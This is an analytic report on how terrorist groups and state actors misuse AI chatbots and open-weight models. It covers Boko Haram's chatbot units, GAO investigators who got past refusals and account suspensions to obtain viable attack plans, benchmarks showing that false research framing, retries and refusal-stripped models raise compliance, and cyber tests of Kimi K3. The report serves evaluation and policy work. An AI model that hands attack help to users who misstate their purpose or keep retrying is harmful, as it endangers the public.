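The group seems to have worried about surveillance. Its trainers provided laptops with encryption and VPN software, which hides a user's location, according to Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. These tools protect a user's devices and location, but they don't hide questions from the company that runs the chatbot. BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide, published in English and Arabic by an Islamic State media outlet in April 2025, that warned supporters about the privacy risks of AI tools.

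Because the group used hosted chatbots, the companies had an opportunity to detect and block its activity. Members mentioned moving to another account when a company blocked one, which suggests that providers caught some of the activity, but does not show that any company realised who the users were. The group's reasons for staying with hosted products could weaken quickly if safeguards improve while small open-weight models become more capable. A group with a dedicated AI unit would be better placed to switch to those models than a lone attacker.

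### Other recorded plots

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The total covers deaths in attacks where somebody used AI at some stage. It is not a count of deaths that AI caused, and some of the attackers would surely have killed people without it.

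The organisation has examined deadly attacks including the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi. It found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has made a narrower count. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI.

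Both counts are probably too low. Arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, as Hadley points out, and include only cases that reached a court. Police may also never check a suspect's chatbot history, or may not disclose what they find. But some of the growth may have occurred because investigators have learned to check and because nearly everyone now uses chatbots.

Boko Haram is unusual among the recorded cases because it is a large organisation that assigned people to use AI. The better-known Western cases mostly involve individuals, often very young. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that some lone attackers now go to chatbots for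 the support that "virtual planners" in conflict zones used to give over social media. Encouragement from a chatbot may matter as much as information to an isolated teenager, but a Boko Haram commander already gets plenty of encouragement from other people.

DW reports that researchers who analysed drone use by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, believe the group has used AI to help modify its drones. Other researchers have seen supporters of extremist groups trade prompts on Telegram and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These supporters are doing a loose, voluntary version of what Boko Haram's units do, without needing a camp or commander.

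Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous, but expects more of them to involve AI in some way. This is close to the view that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming terrorism. The Boko Haram interviews are compatible with that view, but an insurgency that attacks constantly can do a lot of harm with even modest gains in efficiency.

### What the companies and Juelich propose

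OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity and trains its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. It said it can also disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic cited its automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and said that "no single company can counter these threats alone". In the article, neither company mentions finding the accounts that the former members described.

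AI companies also said that their safeguards had improved significantly since the period the study covers. They probably have, though Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models in 2026, about a third of the responses still gave an attacker usable help, so the improvement has been uneven at best.

In July Juelich advised developers to test their models against users who work as the group's members did, sharing methods, getting coaching, trying again after a refusal and switching accounts. A test in which one person asks one question reveals little about such a unit. She asked governments to treat terrorist use of AI as a present security problem and to find out which other groups have had training, how far the practice has spread and what those groups could do with more capable models. She also asked governments, companies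 and researchers to share evidence sooner. In December she again called on governments and technology companies to act, citing new tests by the US Government Accountability Office in which four leading chatbots produced viable attack plans.

Sharing evidence is hard because each party holds a different part of it. A company sees the account but may not know who is behind it, an intelligence agency may know the group but not its accounts, and a researcher like Juelich hears about both a year or two later. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, has proposed a centre where officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies could combine what they know without exposing secrets or customers' data. An American centre would still lack evidence from DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Chow reports that the study has prompted calls for the United States and China to act together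 against terrorists' misuse of chatbots.

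## Two tests of whether AI models help plan attacks

The former Boko Haram members could describe how their group used chatbots, but their memories are an unreliable record of the chatbots' answers. In 2026, two organisations tested AI models directly by asking for help with attacks and keeping the replies. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, spent hours trying to get a complete attack plan from each of four hosted chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism asked many models a large number of separate questions and graded the answers. Its sample included models with their refusals stripped out, so the results also give a rough idea of how much refusals matter.

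### GAO's covert test

GAO normally examines how government agencies work, so secretly testing commercial products was a departure, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people might use commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or harm the economy.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that investigators chose after talking to experts: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The investigators used usage statistics to identify the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed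 as ordinary users and that the companies did not know about the test. GAO's published results refer to the chatbots by the letters A to D and leave out the prompts and the most dangerous parts of the answers.

All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Each suggested a method and a specific target in a major American city, and three suggested when to strike. Each plan took less than 12 hours to develop, though GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

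In every test, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, and each time the investigators got past these safeguards using what GAO calls common techniques. They therefore needed little specialised knowledge of AI, though they did need patience and a fairly clear idea of what a complete plan should contain.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said in an interview quoted by FedScoop that one company's representatives had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. They found that about a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh described this as "almost showing off their safeguards", but GAO still got what it wanted.

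Taken literally, the company's three categories account for every reply and include no harmful ones. Rounding may have hidden a few replies that mattered a great deal, or GAO may have built its plan partly from replies that looked harmless individually. Either way, anyone who judged that chatbot by its refusal rate would have thought it much safer than it was.

### Whether the plans would have worked

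GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews, and asked experts which parts it could safely test. The people it consulted included a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that an attack on the grid would have an effect.

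The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan had roads in the wrong places and that in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such errors. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a beginner to spot and may be fatal. A bomb squad commander told GAO which instructions were sound, but a lone attacker would have to trust the chatbot or experiment.

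The test is strong evidence that public chatbots can provide working instructions, but weaker evidence about what an amateur would manage to do with them. After the planning, an attacker still has to get materials, build or operate something dangerous, avoid the police and go through with the attack. ABC News mentions that Anthropic found users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles using its model.

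Another limit is that GAO ran the experiment only once with each of the four chatbots. All four attempts succeeded, but if the chance of success were one in two, four successes in a row would still happen about one time in sixteen. The results suggest that determined investigators can often get a plan from a leading chatbot, but not that they always can. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO tested two chatbots with one scenario and two with another.

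### Hours instead of weeks or months

In its online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new", but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours, a task that would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

GAO finds that AI helps an attacker by selecting the relevant facts, putting them in order and fitting them to a particular city and date, even though, as skeptics often point out, the dangerous information is already online. NTIA's strict test of marginal risk also requires checking whether other tools could assemble the information just as quickly, which a search engine mostly can't.

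How much time the chatbot saved is less certain. All four of GAO's tests used a chatbot, with no comparison group using web search alone. The 12 hours was therefore measured, but the "weeks or months" the work would otherwise have taken is an estimate. That estimate may be about right for a beginner but much too long for someone with relevant training.

How much the time saved matters also depends on the attacker. In the database of American terrorism cases that Zhang used, a fifth of the plots with usable dates took ten days or less to plan. Those plotters would not have spent months on research, so a chatbot might allow them a more ambitious attack in the same few days. A slower plotter might finish sooner and give friends, relatives and the police less time to notice. For an intelligence service with trained planners, saving a few weeks on a single attack would probably matter little.

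Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO's investigators did this, but an isolated teenager might take much longer, give up after the first suspended account or fail to recognise which answers were good. An experienced group might be quicker than GAO.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. The improvements may well be real. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Fable 5 with much stricter filters in June, after GAO had finished testing. But GAO would have to repeat its test to find out whether such changes would stop the same investigators.

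Anthropic conceded the most in its reply. According to Mascaro, the company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and it said it took the finding seriously. It added that it could not verify GAO's results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked, so Anthropic may have received too little detail to check them. Anthropic also objected to comparing the models with one another, and it was right, because GAO tested each model only once and used two different scenarios.

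Anthropic also said that it uses several safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. This is sensible, but GAO got past however many layers were operating in the spring. Anthropic's defence is stronger for measures that take effect after the model has answered. An account suspension or a call to the police can still interrupt a real plot, and GAO's investigators faced little risk of either because they did not intend to attack anyone.

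Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks.

### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

Walsh thinks the underlying difficulty is that a chatbot can't reliably tell why someone is asking. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measured how much this matters by changing the user's stated reason while keeping the request's technical content the same.

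The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them in a pilot published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models made in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two that outsiders had modified to remove their refusals. Each prompt was a single text question, and the testers did not follow up, try to get round a refusal or ask again.

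They gave one of three kinds of intent:

- With explicit intent, the user said that the purpose was to cause harm.
- With neutral intent, the user mentioned no harmful purpose.
- With benign intent, the user claimed to be a researcher.

The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. Part of this increase is desirable, because analysts who study terrorism have legitimate questions, and a model that treated them all as terrorists would be useless for their work. But a model cannot verify the claim from the text of one question. A company that hosts the model can at least check the account's history or ask for identification.

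A model helped 17 percent of the time when the user had just said that they wanted to hurt people, which is harder to excuse.

Across all the prompts, the models fully refused 57 percent of the time. The next most common response, at 15 percent, was what the organisation calls hedged compliance, in which a model warns that the request is dangerous and then supplies the content anyway. Counting these warnings as refusals would overstate the refusal rate, putting it at 72 percent.

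Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping operations secret, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. That is probably part of the explanation, but many of these subjects also have ordinary uses. Boko Haram's questions about privacy and logistics would rarely have looked harmful either. The benchmark treats every prompt as harmful and every answer as assistance, so it may count some reasonable replies as failures, particularly when the user gave no harmful purpose.

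Whether a model was open or closed did not explain the differences. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had the best results, and MiniMax, an open-weight model from China, did almost as well.

### The comparison with web search

A model that repeats the first page of search results has complied with a request without adding anything. To account for this, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. It then graded how much the model's answer added to those findings. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, it also considered whether the answer was accurate.

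About a third of the responses were more useful than search results to someone preparing a weapon or a mass killing. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information online. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including some for making explosives. At least 13 of those 15 models and seven of those nine had their safeguards in place, since only two of the 27 had had them removed.

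This is compatible with GAO's finding that the information contained nothing new, because the two organisations asked different questions. GAO considered whether the facts were public at all, while Tech Against Terrorism compared an answer with what someone could gather in a limited time. Both results fit the idea that models help mainly by finding and combining scattered information quickly.

The comparison is more informative than a compliance rate alone, but it doesn't show whether a person who read the model's answer would do any better than one who read the search results. Researchers in biology have measured this directly in trials with human participants.

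Tech Against Terrorism argues that the usual search-engine objection rests on the idea that a single answer turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. Someone who is becoming radicalised may instead get many small pieces of help over a long conversation, including encouragement and corrected misunderstandings. This seems plausible, but neither test measured it, because the pilot ended each exchange after one answer and GAO's investigators did not need persuading.

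### The October round

By October, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Some requests began by stating that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Three in five models failed the test.

This result is not comparable with the July figures, because the July headline figures were shares of responses and the October figure was a share of models. In October, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or if it scored below 90 out of 100, so it could refuse nearly everything and still fail. For example, a model that gave such an answer to 1 percent of questions about mass-casualty subjects would have about a 63 percent chance of failing under the first rule alone if it faced 100 of them.

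A strict rule makes sense for such subjects, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. About two in five models passed, so the standard is achievable. The 60 percent figure is the share of models that failed, not how often models help terrorists, and it does not show that models became more willing to help between July and October. The failure rate also depends on how many stripped models the organisation included, since all of those failed.

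The most useful new result compares a model with a copy whose refusals had been removed. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and around three without its refusals. The original rejected dangerous prompts, while the altered copy gave specific details on financing terrorism, carrying out attacks and promoting extremist ideas. Because both versions started from the same model, the drop of about 94 points is good evidence of the effect of removing refusals. July's averages, by contrast, mixed models of many sizes and makers.

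However, Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than the models GAO tested, and some of the specific details the stripped version gave may have been wrong. Stripping can also make a model perform worse. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use. Both may be true, but people who have already broken the licence by building or using a stripped model are unlikely to obey its other terms.

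### How large the gap is

In the July pilot, the two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The table compares them with the averages for the two stated purposes. Tech Against Terrorism's averages may include the stripped models, which would make the other models look more compliant than they were. The last column shows the gap after removing the stripped models from the averages, assuming that each of the 27 models gave the same number of responses and that the stated purpose did not affect the stripped models' compliance.

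| Purpose the user gave | Average compliance | Stripped models | Gap | Gap with stripped models taken out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | 17% | 89% and 100% | 72 to 83 points | 78 to 89 points |
| Research | 42% | 89% and 100% | 47 to 58 points | 51 to 62 points |

On the unadjusted figures, a stripped model was five or six times as likely as the average model to answer someone who admitted wanting to cause harm, but only a little more than twice as likely to answer someone who claimed to be a researcher. The safeguards in the pilot therefore protected mostly against people who admitted bad intentions or accepted the first refusal.

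Tech Against Terrorism calls its pilot figures a lower bound because real attackers can lie and try again. More attempts can considerably raise the success rate with a safeguarded model, but they can add little with a model that has been stripped of its safeguards and already answers nine questions in ten.

If every attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of success, a user would get an answer 61 percent of the time within five attempts and 84 percent of the time within ten. A stripped model that complies with 89 percent of requests would reach nearly 100 percent after two or three attempts. The gap would shrink from 72 percentage points after one attempt to about 16 after ten.

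The real gap probably shrinks more slowly. Attempts aren't independent, because a model that detects a dangerous subject once will tend to detect it again. In the International AI Safety Report's second key update, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. That would still leave a gap of roughly 40 to 50 percentage points between safeguarded models and the stripped models in the pilot, although the two sets of figures come from different tests and models. However, a person who learns from each refusal may do better than one who repeats the question. GAO's investigators succeeded on all four platforms, and two of their four tests involved explosives, the subject on which the models in the pilot refused most reliably.

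Persistence matters more for a whole plan because it requires more than one answer. Someone who needs five pieces of information and asks for each once would get all five about 1 percent of the time at 42 percent compliance, compared with 56 percent at 89 percent compliance. With five attempts at each piece, the 1 percent would rise to 71 percent, again treating the attempts as independent. Safeguards can therefore be quite effective against a casual user but fail against someone with the time and motivation to keep trying for a day.

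GAO did not test a model with its safeguards removed, so nobody knows how much the safeguards slowed its investigators. The investigators presumably lost some of their hours to refusals and suspended accounts. Each failed attempt also gave the companies another chance to notice what they were doing, which the companies would not have had if the investigators had used a private copy of a model without safeguards.

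Stripped models are easy to find. In September 2026 Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, that advertised models without censorship or safety measures. The count does not cover how many people use them or why, and many downloaders probably have no interest in violence. Tech Against Terrorism's Hadley argues that people who worry about losing control of AI in the future have overlooked the open models that others have already altered. He wants independent safety standards, models that are harder to strip and limits on the distribution of customised versions.

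Yet according to Kitson, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations were using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Private use would be hard to detect, but most extremists may also have found public chatbots good enough, as Boko Haram did.

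## Open-weight models that can lose their safeguards: gpt-oss and Kimi K3

Llama 3.1 8B, whose stripped copy did so badly in Tech Against Terrorism's October tests, is small and more than two years old. A stripped copy of a stronger model could do more harm because more of its answers would be right. OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025 after testing how dangerous others could make them. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, four days after two government institutes reported how well it could carry out a cyberattack.

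### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. Their team at OpenAI therefore made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and kept them private.

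The team imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. This fits a state agency or a rich criminal organisation much better than a lone attacker. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology, using a web browser and expert material, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

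They compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its best closed models at the time, to be below that threshold.

The training made a large difference in biology. The original gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered version beat the estimated score of human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

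The training did very little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model failed completely without hints. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts on its own copy of some software, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

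### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the release decision by answering two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to High capability, and OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it had not reached that level even with the company's own training tools. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

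The first answer is the better argument for release because it doesn't rely on what other companies had already published. But its strength depends on how thoroughly OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited, that their supporting software was simple, and that they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep trying better techniques for as long as copies of the model exist.

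The second answer relies on marginal risk. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution. The more serious weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that small increases in risk can add up. Zhang notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models of the time were already within five percentage points of the estimated expert score.

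The scores are now out of date. By April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had passed o3 on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI's method is still useful, because any developer can ask what a capable attacker could turn its model into.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot began serving K3 from its own computers on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests.

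The first is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts with the attacker already inside the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The table also includes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June. The average score for American models on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

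| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 averaged 17 steps, but it succeeded completely in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models had managed six or seven. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had a one in ten chance, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, though one success in ten is a very rough basis for that estimate. The simulated network also had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

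Irregular, which also tests models for hacking ability, reports similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. On its harder set of challenges, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the safeguards that surround the public versions of the American models. The comparison therefore shows what each model can do, but an ordinary customer of an American company would get less than the table suggests. For an attacker whom those safeguards do stop, K3 might be more useful despite its lower scores. Such safeguards did not stop GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 Claude Code campaign.

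### How well safeguards survive

A model can lose its refusals without becoming noticeably less capable. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while it kept its scores on general tests. They had OpenAI's expertise and tools, so a model may lose more capability when an amateur removes its refusals.

Refusals were no more effective a year later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the models' safeguards hardly impeded testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but this barely slowed the testers.

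Some researchers are trying to make models tamper-resistant, so that further training can't easily restore what the developer removed. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that future releases would probably need tamper resistance, among other things. In 2026 AISI still thought that no approach could guarantee safety, though several together might reduce the risk meaningfully.

Filtering the training data has worked better than most defences, but the two companies have had mixed results with it. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the data is a mild measure, though, and a model may learn most of what it needs from the remaining half.

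Moonshot tried filtering with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. The company removed data related to hacking and kept general programming data. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81 percent, which was higher than K3 but lower than the 90.5 percent scored by a similar unfiltered version, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

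The filtering may have had little effect because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. It also probably left whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can do that and still greatly increase what people can do without safeguards, as long as some closed model is better at hacking.

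### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI values this time because defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards.

Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give figures for how far open-weight models lag in general capability. For hacking, in addition to AISI's estimate, there is one from Epoch AI in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

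| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
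| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's two figures show that the lag depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old when the weights came out. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared, so quoting only the lag at release gives the shortest figure.

The choice of test matters even more. K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 percent to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. K3 was only 95 days behind in general capability when Moonshot released it, but it completed none of the 41 browser attacks. A short lag in general capability is therefore weak evidence about any particular dangerous skill.

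In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Tests of K3.1 Pro have now largely settled that question. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, in November.

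AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. The rise in capability probably matters more to defenders, because a model that is half a year behind can still do damage if people update their software slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

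### The argument over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities more cheaply. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, American companies could lengthen it by guarding their services better, but they would gain little if distillation is a minor reason.

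Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cites an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

K3's test results don't settle the argument. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker than the American models at building exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of those models block many such requests, which would leave a copier few examples to learn from. But Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to using much more computing power in the later stages of training, which would be Moonshot's own work. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release,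 compared with 64 for K3.1 Pro. Distillation could explain the difference, but Amazon could also have put less effort into its model. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the developers can do.

### Who can run a model this large

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, estimates the memory needed in bytes by multiplying the number of weights by the bits used to store each one, then dividing by eight. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. At the same precision, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre chip, and gpt-oss-20b needs about 10, which fits in a good gaming computer.

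K3 barely fits in a single Nvidia server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a widely used program for running models. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X chips. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial services, but the eight-chip figure is more relevant to a threat actor, who doesn't need to serve thousands of customers at once.

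An actor without such a server can rent one. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* advertises rentals to developers who can't afford the hardware. The cheapest option is to pay a company that already runs the model. The following table shows who could plausibly use each option.

| How the actor runs K3 | Who could do it | Who might notice or intervene |
|---|---|---|
| On its own server | Intelligence services, large companies, perhaps the richest criminal groups | Hardly anyone after the chips are delivered |
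| On a rented server | Groups with money and a few technical people | The rental company, which knows who pays but may not see what the model does |
| Through a hosting company | Almost anyone with a means of payment | The host, which can filter requests, keep records and close accounts |

Altering K3 is harder than running it. DigitalOcean notes that the four-bit format is for running the model and that further training needs higher precision. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take up 5.6 terabytes, and training needs even more memory. Far fewer groups could remove K3's safeguards than could run it, though others could use a republished copy. Would-be hackers may not need such a copy, since K3 attempted the institutes' attacks without modification.

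Most insurgent groups and nearly all lone attackers would therefore depend on a host, which is easy to find. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged $3 for a million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $15 for a million of output. The institutes allowed each attempt at the network attack up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $300 and $1,500 at those prices, so the cost would stop few people.

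A host can restore most of the safeguards that a developer loses on release, including monitoring and account bans, but each host decides whether to do so. Moonshot has some influence over the largest hosts, because its licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Smaller hosts need no such agreement, and a criminal host would ignore the licence.

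## Russian military intelligence and open-weight models

Two operations that researchers have linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used open-weight models in different ways. CopyCop, a network of false news sites, probably ran uncensored copies of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. LAMEHUG, malware that appeared in Ukraine in July 2025, sent its requests to a Qwen model that Hugging Face made available online.

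### Who runs CopyCop

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, attributes the CopyCop network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who has lived in Russia since 2016. The company thinks he has support from the GRU and from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. CopyCop's sites are part of Storm-1516, a wider campaign of forged stories and videos.

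Recorded Future based the GRU link on the Washington Post and the US Treasury, which said that the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers. More evidence came in November 2026, when hackers published files from his computers that the German outlet CORRECTIV had examined in advance. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. One receipt was for 108,000 roubles, then about €1,500, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026).

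*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) identifies Khoroshevsky as a GRU officer working under cover at the think tank. In May 2022 he asked Dougan to promote two channels spreading a conspiracy theory about American-backed laboratories, and Dougan did so immediately. But Faktenfackel points out that the leak doesn't show that Khoroshevsky belongs to the GRU. That claim comes from the Washington Post, which cited documents from a European intelligence service. The receipts also predate Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, so they can't show who paid for the servers that ran it.

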